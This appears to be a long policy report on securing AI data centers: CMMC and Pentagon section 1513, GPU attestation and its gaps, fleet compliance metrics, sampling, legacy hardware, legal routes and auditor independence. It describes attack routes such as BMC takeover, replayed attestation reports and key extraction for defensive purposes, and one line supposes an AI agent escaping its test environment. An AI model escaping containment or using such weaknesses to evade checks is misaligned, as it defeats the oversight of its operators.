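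Daily results don't require much bandwidth, even with the slow connections proposed for highly secure sites. If 10,000 servers each produced 60 results of 100 bytes, the total would be 60 megabytes. Sending this at 1 megabit per second would take eight minutes.

But the results would help an attacker, because they list which machines are failing and why. The operator should keep the details on site for the auditor and give customers only totals, such as "three of 10,000 BMCs failed, and staff fixed all three within six hours".

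Automated checks also work less well with hardware than with cloud services. A cloud platform can report its network rules through a software interface, and those rules usually determine which traffic gets through. But altered firmware can give a false report, software can't confirm that a guard is awake, and a person has to test shielding with a transmitter. For these requirements, 20x offers a sensible timetable for manual checks, but another source has to supply the tests.

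CMMC's controls also leave out much of what an AI data center needs, because SP 800-171 is about keeping information confidential. A contractor could meet all 110 requirements and have no second site, no limit on lost training work and no way to shut down an AI agent that has escaped its test environment. A profile for AI data centers could reasonably copy CMMC's scoring method but not its list of requirements.

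A profile also needs a plan for changes to the standards it cites. CMMC still uses the second revision of SP 800-171, while a proposed rule for nearly all federal contractors uses the third. Secureframe warns that companies with both defense and civilian contracts may have to meet both revisions at once. An AI profile should name the version it uses and set a period when operators may follow either the old version or its replacement.

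### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI framework

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to extend this kind of scheme to AI by developing a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems it acquires. The section covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a model, as well as the finished software.

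The framework has to cover security monitoring as well as risks from staff and suppliers, tampering with AI systems, and theft or accidental exposure. It is supposed to be based on risk, with the strongest protection for highly capable systems that would attract the most capable attackers. This is close to what the Foundation for American Innovation and RAND want, but the section leaves the Pentagon to set the controls, thresholds and tests.

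Section 1513 also directs the department to build on existing frameworks and gives CMMC as an example. The department would then put the requirements into contracts with companies that develop, deploy, store or host the covered AI. The requirements could therefore affect an operator that runs a contractor's model in a rented data hall, but they wouldn't affect a laboratory that does no business with the department.

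The law required a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or how far work on the framework has progressed. Less than a month after it, the Pentagon suspended the part of CMMC that would have made outside assessments routine.

The suspension leaves section 1513 in place but makes CMMC a less convenient foundation for the AI framework. If the framework became an extension of CMMC now, a contractor could assess its own protection of model weights and report the score, and contracting officers couldn't require a private assessor to check it under the current pause. Self-assessment might be tolerable for an office chatbot. For a model that foreign intelligence services want to steal, the Pentagon should use its own assessors or create a separate audit requirement, because a false score could stay on file long after the weights were stolen.

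## Measuring compliance over a mixed fleet

The sample firmware requirement suggested earlier is that every device must run an approved version signed by its maker. An operator with machines of different makes and ages can't show this the same way for all of them. A recent Nvidia GPU can sign a statement about its own firmware. A custom chip's firmware may be checkable only with the operator's own tools, and an old GPU may report only a version number, which altered firmware could fake.

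If an auditor treats these answers as equal, the fleet will look safer than it is. But if the auditor accepts only signed statements, an operator could fail because of equipment it bought years before anyone asked for such statements.

### One rule, several kinds of evidence

The evidence varies even within a single device. Nvidia's GB200 systems use a switch tray to help connect the accelerators in a rack. Nvidia says five parts of the tray can supply signed statements about their firmware: the BMC, an FPGA (a reprogrammable chip), the processor's startup software and two switch chips. A TPM (a security chip) signs a sixth statement, about the files that start the operating system and some startup settings. The BMC collects the first five, but the TPM's statement comes over a different network connection, so an auditor who queried only the BMC would miss it.

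The approved versions also differ. Nvidia issues expected values for each product and firmware release, in two possible formats, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body. One of these formats still follows a draft standard that may change, according to Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. Nvidia's release notes show that the minimum firmware for confidential computing differs even between the H100, H20 and H800, which are GPUs of the same generation.

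The profile's main text could require "a signed measurement that matches a value the maker has published". Versions and formats belong in the annex, which could also list the products that can supply such a measurement and the next best evidence for those that can't.

### How attestation works

Signed statements of this kind are the product of attestation. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, examined how it works on Nvidia's H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Together with Nvidia's documents, their work gives roughly this sequence:

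1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Only one small security processor inside the GPU can read it, and the chip derives another key from it for signing reports.
2. The verifier, which is the software that checks the device, sends a nonce. This is a random number for one use only, so the device can't answer with an old report.
3. The device measures its firmware and settings by computing a hash of them, a short digital fingerprint that changes if the firmware changes.
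4. The device signs the measurements and the nonce. A chain of certificates connects its signing key to Nvidia.
5. The verifier checks the signature, checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, and compares the measurements with the expected values.
6. The verifier gives a verdict, and the operator or customer decides whether to trust the device with any data.

The verdict contains more detail than an overall pass or fail. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists separate results for the measurements, nonce and certificates, along with the firmware versions. Operators should keep all of these, because a revoked certificate and an unexpected measurement call for different responses.

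On the switch tray, the BMC relays most of the reports, and it is one of the parts most worth attacking. An attacker who controls the BMC can't forge the other parts' signatures, because the BMC doesn't have their keys. The attacker could withhold a report, so the profile should count a missing report as a failure. The attacker could also replay an old report if the auditor lets the BMC choose the nonce, which one of Nvidia's interfaces allows. The auditor should always supply the nonce to prevent this.

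Attestation also requires a lot of trust in the manufacturer. Nvidia both vouches for its networking devices and supplies the expected values, as its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains. For GPUs, it also runs a remote verification service. Intel describes a setup with two independent verifiers, but Intel's service checks the processor and Nvidia's checks the GPU, so the GPU check still depends on Nvidia. If Nvidia signed harmful firmware by mistake or under pressure, the GPU would pass attestation.

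An operator can run its own verifier instead of using Nvidia's service, but it would still need Nvidia's expected values. A closed network like the one in the SL5 draft would need a local verifier, since nothing inside it can contact Nvidia. Staff would have to bring new expected values and lists of revoked certificates into the network, and the profile should limit how old these can be.

### What a verdict can miss

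A genuine GPU can fail attestation even when there is no attack. Nvidia repairs some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, by permanently turning off faulty memory channels. The repair changes the GPU's measurements, and older drivers don't recognize the change as legitimate, so the GPU fails until the operator updates the driver. If 0.5% of 38,000 GPUs with older drivers had this repair, the operator would see 190 false failures.

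Updates can also cause odd results. Nvidia expects the two switch chips on a tray to run the same firmware except briefly, when only one has been updated. A profile could allow this mismatch for, say, an hour during an update the operator has recorded in advance.

A passing GPU check also may not cover the driver on the host computer. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports loading a modified driver on the host and still passing the check. A reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware running on it. The host's driver presumably belongs in the measurement of the virtual machine, the software-defined computer that runs the customer's programs. The operator therefore also needs a signed report from the processor, and a dashboard that shows only the GPU's result would be falsely reassuring.

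Attestation also doesn't show whether genuine firmware is secure. If the approved version has a flaw that lets an attacker in, every machine running it will still match the expected value.

### Confidential computing and its limits

Confidential computing uses attestation to decide whether a machine may receive data. The processor sets up a protected virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys the operator's software never has. The GPU then joins the protected area and exchanges data with the processor over an encrypted link. On the system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the customer checks a signed report from the Intel processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the attestation chain passes.

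Confidential computing could help with the "trust dilemma" between operators, model owners and tenants. A model owner could refuse to send the weights to a rented server until the server had passed a security check. The protection is meant to hold even if an attacker controls the host's operating system, reaches the GPU through the BMC or installs different firmware on it. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked wider use of confidential computing fourth in importance among their AI security priorities.

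The protection that confidential computing provides depends on the GPU generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) compares the H100 with Blackwell's B100, although no cloud provider offered the B100 with confidential computing enabled at the time.

| What an attacker might intercept | H100 | B100 |
|---|---|---|
| Data between the processor and the GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Data in the GPU's memory | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
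| Data between GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection | Not encrypted | Encrypted |

The process for checking a single GPU is the same on both generations, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, so two GPUs can both pass while protecting their data differently. Protection also depends on the mode, since Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to gain speed. A requirement for confidential computing should therefore specify which links need encryption and which mode the GPU must be in.

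Independent researchers have found it hard to examine the design. Most of Nvidia's firmware is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to work out what each part does by intercepting messages between the software and the GPU. Public descriptions disagreed about which internal processor handles attestation. The team told Nvidia about the security problems it found. Its platform couldn't use several GPUs together in confidential mode, so the experiments don't show how well the protection works across a cluster.

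They also point out that the GPU's protection depends on the processor's. Other researchers have found flaws in the protected environments of both AMD and Intel processors, and operators need firmware updates to fix them. An attacker who breaks into the protected virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. Thiergart and colleagues raise the same concern about Blackwell, whose memory isolation and code checks rely on the processor. They want accelerators that can block the host computer's access on their own, which a research design called Ascend-CC tries to do.

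Physical attacks are the other large gap, because vendors' threat models exclude them. Researchers have reconstructed AI models by monitoring the connections that carry data to memory and between chips, and others have extracted information from a GPU's electromagnetic signals. Encryption makes monitoring the connections harder but doesn't stop someone from opening the chip itself. Opening a chip is difficult and often destroys it, but a state that has stolen or bought several GPUs can destroy a few and still have others to try.

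A thief who extracted one device's key could read that device's data and also use the key on another machine to sign false reports that pass as genuine. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, raise this problem for chips that report their location, and doubt that existing AI chips can resist well-funded states. The operator should at least raise an alarm if one device identity reports from two places at once.

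Confidential computing is still useful in an early phase because it protects well against a malicious administrator working remotely. But an operator that cites it as a reason to have fewer guards has misunderstood what the vendors promise. They don't promise availability either, since whoever controls the host can turn the machine off.

### Accelerators from AMD, Google and Amazon

Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, extending to a whole rack with Vera Rubin. It also claims nearly full speed, which needs an independent test because this is a sales page, but an auditor can still use the page to decide what to ask for.

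It is less clear what signed evidence AMD's, Google's and Amazon's accelerators can give an outsider. AMD's server processors can attest protected virtual machines, but that attestation doesn't cover an AMD accelerator in the same server. According to Microsoft in October 2023, AMD was among the first companies to try publishing a short security audit of its MI300X accelerators. Such an audit is useful evidence about the product, but it doesn't show what a particular card is running.

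Google and Amazon design accelerators and run data centers that use them. If such a company gave its own chips a signed pass, it would be the maker, operator and verifier, so a customer could reasonably ask for more than the pass.

A profile should therefore ask every vendor the same questions, including Nvidia:

- Does each device have its own key, and who can read it?
- Which firmware and settings do the measurements cover?
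- Where can an outsider get the expected values?
- Can an auditor check a report without using the vendor's service?

Until a vendor has answered these questions, its chips belong with the ones that only the operator's tools can check. Those tools can catch an outdated version or a wrong setting, but their results are weak evidence against tampering. The auditor can improve the evidence by removing a few devices at random and reading their firmware chips directly.

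### Outside reviews of firmware

Attestation can't measure the quality of genuine firmware, so somebody has to examine the code. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, has a program for this called SAFE. *The OCP Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (S.A.F.E.) Program* covers processors, GPUs, network controllers, storage devices and other hardware with updatable firmware. Many buyers can rely on one review instead of each commissioning their own.

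The device's maker hires a reviewer from an approved list. The reviewer looks for weaknesses, the maker fixes them, and the reviewer tests again. At the maker's request, the reviewer then writes a short report for publication. NCC Group, one of the reviewers, explains that nothing is published unless the maker explicitly requests it. The maker has to publish the short report to claim the endorsement, which covers one combination of product and firmware version.

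IOActive (2026), another reviewer, describes Scope 3, the part of the program that deals with physical attacks. Reviewers examine the root of trust and the storage of long-term secrets, measure the signals that leak from the chip, and try to cause faults in it. Confidential computing leaves out roughly these attacks. A profile could require a Scope 3 review for accelerators that hold valuable weights and accept a simpler review for a storage controller.

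SAFE has weaknesses as an audit. A device's maker chooses and pays the reviewer, and an unfavourable review can stay secret. When the program started, reviewers qualified through a self-assessment, according to Lightwave's *Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program addresses data center security issues*. The full report is confidential, so a data center's auditor may see only the short version. The profile should require operators to ask for the full report when they buy accelerators, and to record any refusal.

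Reviews are most useful when combined with attestation. In 2023, Intel planned to demonstrate a system connecting the two. Attestation would identify the firmware on a machine, and a SAFE report would show that an outsider had examined it. An auditor could then calculate the share of the fleet that runs reviewed firmware.

That share will drop after every update, because each endorsement covers only one version. An operator shouldn't delay an urgent security fix to wait for a review. The profile could allow new firmware to run for 90 days without a review, or longer if the maker shows the reviewer that only a few lines changed. The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* is meant to review updates continuously, which would help if makers paid for it.

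### A fleet of 60,000 accelerators

Suppose an operator has 60,000 accelerators. Of these, 38,000 are recent models that can attest, and 10,000 are custom chips that the operator checks with its own tools. The other 12,000 are older and give no signed evidence. The operator gets results for the first two groups and announces that 98% of its accelerators passed.

| Group | Accelerators | Evidence | Passed | Share of group |
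|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 38,000 | Signed reports | 37,620 | 99% |
| Custom | 10,000 | Operator's own tools | 9,420 | 94.2% |
| Older | 12,000 | None that is signed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Whole fleet | 60,000 | Mixed | 47,040 | 78.4% |

The announcement is true of the 48,000 accelerators that reported, but only 78.4% of the fleet has passed any check, and only 62.7% has passed with a signed report. The 12,960 accelerators that have not passed either failed or have no usable result.

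Two measures explain the difference. Coverage is the share of the fleet with a current result, and the pass rate is the share of those results that are passes. Multiplying them gives the share of the fleet that has passed:

48,000 ÷ 60,000 = 80% coverage

47,040 ÷ 48,000 = 98% pass rate

80% × 98% = 78.4% of the fleet

The share of the whole fleet that passes is the hardest figure to manipulate. If the operator stopped collecting results from the 960 accelerators that failed, the pass rate would rise to 100% and coverage would fall to 78.4%, but this share would stay the same. The operator could still raise it to 79.7% by leaving those 960 off the inventory, unless the auditor checks the total against purchase records.

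The profile should also define a pass, and the operator should give an accelerator a full pass only if the server around it passes too. An attacker who takes over a server's BMC threatens every accelerator in that server, even if all of them attest perfectly. This rule will make the first published figures look bad, and the profile's owner should expect complaints. Suppose a server has 18 parts to check, including eight accelerators and eight network cards. If each part passes 99% of the time and failures are independent, all 18 pass only about 83% of the time.

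Operators should publish the figures for each kind of evidence separately, as in the table. Otherwise an operator could replace signed reports with results from its own tools, and the total wouldn't change.

### Old results and old exceptions

Freshness is the time since a device last gave a valid result. A machine that passed in March may have different firmware in June, so results need an expiry date. Suppose the limit is seven days and 3,000 accelerators that passed haven't reported within that time. They no longer count, so coverage falls from 80% to 75%, and the share of the fleet that has passed falls to 73.4%. The pass rate hardly changes, which is another reason not to publish it alone.

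A newly signed attestation report can contain an old measurement. For a protected virtual machine, the signed measurement describes the software loaded at launch. If the machine has been running for two months, a new nonce shows that the report is new, but the software may have changed since the measurement. The operator should record the dates of both the report and the measurement, and set a maximum age for each. Thiergart and colleagues want continuous attestation checks, with logs that reveal any tampering, but repeated checks won't help much if the device only repeats an old measurement.

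Restarting every server daily would refresh the measurements but ruin a training run. The schedule in the sample firmware requirement is more practical, and a restart from a checkpoint is a convenient time for an extra measurement.

The operator should also measure each exception's age from the date it was first granted. A 90-day exception that is about to expire after seven renewals is almost two years old, although the paperwork may show an age of less than 90 days. The operator should report how many exceptions are open, how many it has renewed, and the age of the oldest. An average age would be less useful, because a hundred new exceptions would keep it low even if another were five years old.

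### What a sample can prove

Auditors can't take apart 60,000 accelerators, so they will sometimes have to inspect a sample. If they pick 300 at random and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This is because if 1% of the fleet were faulty, the chance of finding no failures in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

This is good evidence that the operator generally follows its own rules. But 1% of this fleet is 600 accelerators, and an attacker may need only one. If one accelerator has an implant (hidden malicious hardware or firmware), a sample of 300 has a 0.5% chance of including it. The table shows the chance of including at least one bad accelerator for two sample sizes.

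| Bad accelerators in the fleet | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 39% | 99% |
| 600 | 95% | Almost 100% |

Even these chances hold only if the test always recognizes an implant. To have a 95% chance of including the only bad accelerator, the auditor would have to test 57,000 of them, or 95% of the fleet, and testing the rest would add little work. Testing a new sample of 300 every week helps a little, giving about a 23% chance of including that accelerator at least once in a year.

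Sampling works much better for faults that many devices share. Under the SL5 draft, companies would test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation gives valid reports, and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. These features should work the same way on every unit of a model, so testing a few units can reveal a bad design, but it would probably miss a single accelerator that somebody altered during delivery.

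The auditor should also sample each group separately. A random sample of 300 from the whole fleet would include only about 60 older accelerators. If all 60 passed, the auditor could conclude only that the failure rate among older accelerators was probably below 5%, which could still mean 600 failures. A separate sample of 300 older accelerators with no failures would lower that limit to 1%, or 120 failures. The extra work is justified because the auditor has the least other evidence about this group.

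The auditor has to choose the sample, preferably on the day of the audit, using serial numbers from the purchase records. If the operator can choose or prepare the machines, these calculations mean very little.

Attestation should therefore cover every device that supports it, while auditors check a sample of devices to test whether the attestation system reports accurately. The test device suggested earlier for automated checks could be a spare accelerator with unapproved firmware.

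### What to do with old hardware

The 12,000 older accelerators make up a fifth of the fleet and cannot produce signatures, whatever the policy requires. The sample firmware requirement would exempt a device for 90 days, allow one renewal, and then require the operator to take it out of service. Applied literally, it would remove all 12,000 within six months. Replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $360 million, if the operator could get that many.

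The operator has four options, which it can combine:

| Option | What the operator does | What the auditor can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Moves the accelerators to a network with no route to stored weights | Try to reach the storage from several of them | Somebody may add a route later |
| Compensate | Seals the racks, monitors traffic from outside, and reinstalls firmware from a trusted copy | Inspect the seals and read some firmware chips directly | Altered firmware may fake the reinstallation |
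| Limit the work | Runs only public models and other less sensitive jobs | Compare job records with the list of permitted models | Users may bring sensitive data to a permitted job |
| Retire | Removes the accelerators and destroys any storage in them | Match serial numbers with disposal records | The operator loses the capacity |

Limiting what old machines run is usually the best first step. A public model has no secret weights to steal, so running it on an old GPU is much less risky than running a frontier model there. For similar reasons, the SL5 draft lets lower-risk models run outside the enclaves. The operator should also isolate the old machines, because an attacker could otherwise use them to reach the rest of the data center.

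A job that uses protected weights shouldn't mix old and new accelerators. In a large training job, each accelerator may hold part of the model in its memory, and the older ones could leak their part even if the newer ones pass attestation. The software that assigns jobs to machines can enforce this rule, and the auditor can test it by submitting a dummy job that requests both kinds.

Compensating controls make more sense when the operator needs the old machines for sensitive work. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often substitute for technical checks that aren't available yet. They had international agreements in mind, with inspectors who count chips and install cameras, but the same methods would work here. Cameras and seals can show that nobody has opened a rack since the last inspection, but not that the firmware was sound when the rack was closed. The operator should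 therefore read the firmware chips before the racks are sealed, or at least those on the servers that will hold the most valuable weights.

Scher and Thiergart also discuss adding a secure processor to existing chips to monitor what the chips do. They estimated in 2024 that one version could take less than two years to design and test. A profile shouldn't rely on such a processor until operators can buy one and an outsider has tested it.

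Once isolation and work limits are in place, the operator can report a separate pass rate for the accelerators allowed to use protected weights. If those are the 48,000 in the recent and custom groups, the rate is 98%, which is now a meaningful figure. The operator should still publish the whole-fleet rate of 78.4% beside it, and the auditor should check that the 960 accelerators that failed aren't running protected jobs.

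The older group also needs an end date. A single three-year exemption for the whole group, with no renewals, would be easier to manage than 12,000 separate ones and would give the operator time to replace the accelerators as they wear out. Buyers could keep the group from growing by making signed evidence a condition of every new order.

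## What could make a profile binding, and who would audit it

A buyer can refuse accelerators that give no signed evidence, but so far nothing obliges an operator to follow a security profile for the whole facility. State law, critical-infrastructure status, export licences, customer contracts and insurance could each create that obligation. They differ most in which companies they cover. Most new rules on frontier AI apply to the company that trains the model, which may not be the company that runs the building.

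| Route | Instrument | Security it requires | Who checks | On failure | Reaches the operator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Illinois SB 315 | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Only if it also develops frontier models |
| Critical-infrastructure status | A proposed new federal sector for AI data centers | Federal minimum standards, still unwritten | The agency in charge of the sector | Depends on later rules | Yes |
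| Export licences | Conditions on US chips in overseas data centers | Control over who uses the chips, sometimes site security | The Commerce Department | Loss of access to US chips | Yes, but only abroad |
| Customer contracts | A hosting agreement | Whatever the customer can negotiate | The customer or its auditor | Withheld payment or termination | Yes |
| Insurance | A condition in the policy | Whatever the insurer asks for | The insurer, often only after a loss | A refused claim | Yes |

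### Illinois and California

SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties are for developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply. One of the framework's ten subjects is how the developer protects unreleased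 model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers.

The act sets no minimum for that protection. The developer describes its own practices and the auditor checks them against the description, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. But the framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards and industry best practices, and a developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If a developer wrote a data center profile into its framework, the voluntary profile would become a legal duty for that developer. This is probably the quickest way to make a profile binding in the United States, although the threat of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

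The act requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death, bodily injury or another harm on the act's list. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly might never trigger a report. A profile should require a report of any confirmed theft, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

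The penalties are also small. For the smallest company covered by the audit rule, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. A published audit that describes serious failures could cost a developer more than that in lost customers.

A company that only rents out computing capacity has no duties under the act. If a laboratory trains its model in a rented hall, the audit covers the laboratory, and the hall's operator doesn't have to let the auditor in unless a contract requires it.

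California has regulated the auditors instead. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, CIO Dive reported. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, and SB 813 covers how outside organizations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the bill, describes minimum standards for AI audits carried out under any state statute. By March 2026, the bill also prohibited conflicts of interest and unauthorized disclosure and had a state agency handle reports of misconduct, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*.

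A registry doesn't itself require audits, however. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no audit requirement. A draft would have required annual audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. It is also unclear whether someone who tests BMCs and door alarms would count as auditing an "AI system".

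Illinois's audits may never start in their present form. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state passed the law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would bar states from imposing new third-party auditing obligations on AI developers. In November, one of the two lawmakers who wrote the bill proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Since the bar applies to developers, a state law on data center operators might survive either version.

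### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The accord has four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

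Each company can choose its own auditor and test under the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, but have no common auditor or testing method. Those meetings could adopt a data center profile faster than a legislature could. But the accord's controls mostly concern what a model might do, such as hacking or helping to make a weapon, and have little to do with model theft. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the approach corporate self-policing, and a company would not be breaking the law if it skipped the audit it promised.

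Some signatories run their own data centers, so the accord could have some effect on those buildings. Amazon and Microsoft, which host models for other companies, didn't sign.

### Critical-infrastructure status

A 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-22, divides US critical infrastructure into 16 sectors and puts a federal agency in charge of each. AI data centers don't have their own sector and instead fall under several, with different agencies. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) finds that no agency is responsible for analyzing new risks to them or leading the response to an attack. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, and operators rarely report physical intrusions, because they don't have to.

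The think tank wants a 17th critical infrastructure sector under the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with federal baselines for physical and cyber security. This would cover data center operators directly, regardless of who owns the models they host. But designation alone probably wouldn't lead to fines. Someone would still have to write the baselines, decide who inspects the data centers, and give the inspectors the power to act on what they find.

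Unlike the others, this route could also cover the outside utilities that data centers depend on. Chinese state hackers spent ten months inside a small-town electricity and water utility in Massachusetts. A data center operator can't audit its water company, and data center inspectors have no authority over the controls at the pumping station. American Security Project recommends a federal body to coordinate the sectors, which could at least compare the rules for data centers with those for utilities.

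### Export licences

The Commerce Department can make security a condition of receiving US chips. In 2024, it created an advance approval for overseas data centers, the Data Center Validated End User authorization. Applicants had to describe their physical and digital security, and US officials could inspect the site. The authorization is close to what a profile needs, because the operator itself applies for it and can lose it.

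Recent measures have focused on who uses the chips. On November 16, 2026, the department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A week later, the department put Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, and six other firms on its Entity List, which restricts their access to US technology. Megaspeed had faced allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. In early December, members of Congress were still trying to add more chip controls to the annual defense bill.

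An operator could satisfy rules like these by knowing every customer and the location of every chip, and still leave its BMCs open to tenants. An export licence could close that gap by requiring the operator to meet the first phase of a profile before the chips ship. The sanction is severe enough for operators to take seriously, but it's slow and blunt. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that the department had passed its Megaspeed investigation to the Justice Department in late 2025, about a year before the listing. Refusing to sell an operator more chips also doesn't protect the weights already in its data center, and a US company training a model in Texas doesn't need an export licence.

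### Contracts and insurance

For most commercial operators, customer contracts are likely to matter sooner than any of these rules. The US government already sets security requirements this way, through FedRAMP and the defence contracts that CMMC covers. American Security Project notes that FedRAMP's physical security rules don't apply to the 70% to 77% of critical-infrastructure operators that are privately owned.

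A laboratory that rents a data hall could name the profile and its version in the hosting agreement. The agreement could give the laboratory's auditor the right to arrive unannounced, set a deadline for fixing each kind of gap, and let the laboratory withhold payment or move its model if the operator misses a deadline. Developers under SB 315 and companies that signed the EU code have an extra reason to ask for these terms, because they are responsible for their frameworks wherever the weights are stored.

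A small laboratory has little bargaining power over security terms because demand for AI computing exceeds supply, so an operator can tell it to accept the standard terms or leave. A large customer can insist on stricter terms, and other customers in the same building may benefit because they share the same management network and guards.

Insurance could work in a similar way. IAPS suggested that companies might show insurers that they meet a standard, and an insurer could go further and require operators to isolate the management network as a condition of cover. If an operator said its BMCs were isolated but an intruder on the office network broke in through one, the insurer could refuse the claim.

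An insurance discount is probably too weak an incentive for expensive safeguards. An operator that pays $3 million a year for cover would save $300,000 from a 10% discount for following the profile. A safeguard that slows training by 1% would cost it about $600,000 a year on the 10,000-accelerator cluster described earlier. Stolen weights are also hard to insure, because the owner still has its copy and nobody knows how much money it has lost to the thief's copy. Many policies also exclude acts of war, so they don't cover attacks like the ones in the Gulf.

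### Finding people who can do the audits

SB 315 requires an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models". Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers also look at companies that already audit cybersecurity.

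For a data center, that last group may be the better place to start. Someone who can judge whether a model would help build a weapon may have no experience with BMCs. A profile should therefore specify the competence auditors need in each subject. Audit teams could share a specialist in firmware or cooling, as long as the report states who tested what.

Auditors also need an agreed method, and Gekker and colleagues' agenda is some evidence that people in the field think one is missing. More than 20 people contributed to its interviews and workshop. Participants ranked possible priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and specialists then wrote a chapter on each of the leading ones.

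Protocols and tools for auditing the security of AI companies ranked seventh in importance. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system as a real adversary would, ranked second in cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The participants seem to have regarded them as cheap and useful more than urgent. Gekker and colleagues want these tests matched to particular adversaries and extended to the infrastructure the models run on. That would help supply the pass mark that RAND's levels lack.

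Some authors have ties to Irregular, which sells both audits and red-teaming and whose researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The conflict of interest therefore affects the rankings as well as the advice. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND's reviewers checked for bias, but even without bias, the difference between seventh and tenth place means very little with so few participants. The argument for a common method would hold even if auditing had ranked last, because without one, two auditors can inspect the same building and disagree about whether it passed.

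### Independence and liability

Under SB 315, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest in the report. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire it again the next year. The act doesn't expressly stop an audit firm from selling advice on how to pass to the developer it audits, though the firm would presumably have to disclose that work as a conflict.

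At little cost, the body that maintains the profile could assign auditors from an approved list, replace the auditor at each facility every three years, and bar firms from auditing any system they helped design. Operators would still pay for the audits, through a common fund.

Rotating auditors is harder if only a few firms qualify. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on exported US AI, lists this concentration among its open questions, along with accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability. The consultancy discloses an interest in such a scheme. Concentration also creates a security risk, because a spy inside a firm that audits every frontier laboratory would learn the weaknesses of all of them.

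Liability is the least settled of these questions. The penalties in SB 315 apply to developers. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor that gets them wrong. Private parties can't sue under the act.

It would be fairer to hold auditors liable for their own work than for every later breach. An auditor that claims to have tested 300 accelerators but tested only 30 should pay, while one that tested all 300 and missed a single implant shouldn't. Making auditors pay for every breach would be a mistake because few firms would accept those terms, and those that did might be unable to cover the loss. If a model's weights cost $300 million to produce and an audit costs $600,000, a 0.2% chance of having to pay for a theft would cancel out the whole fee.

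### Secret buildings and sensitive reports

Auditors need to see material that operators have good reasons to keep confidential. SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking and copying.

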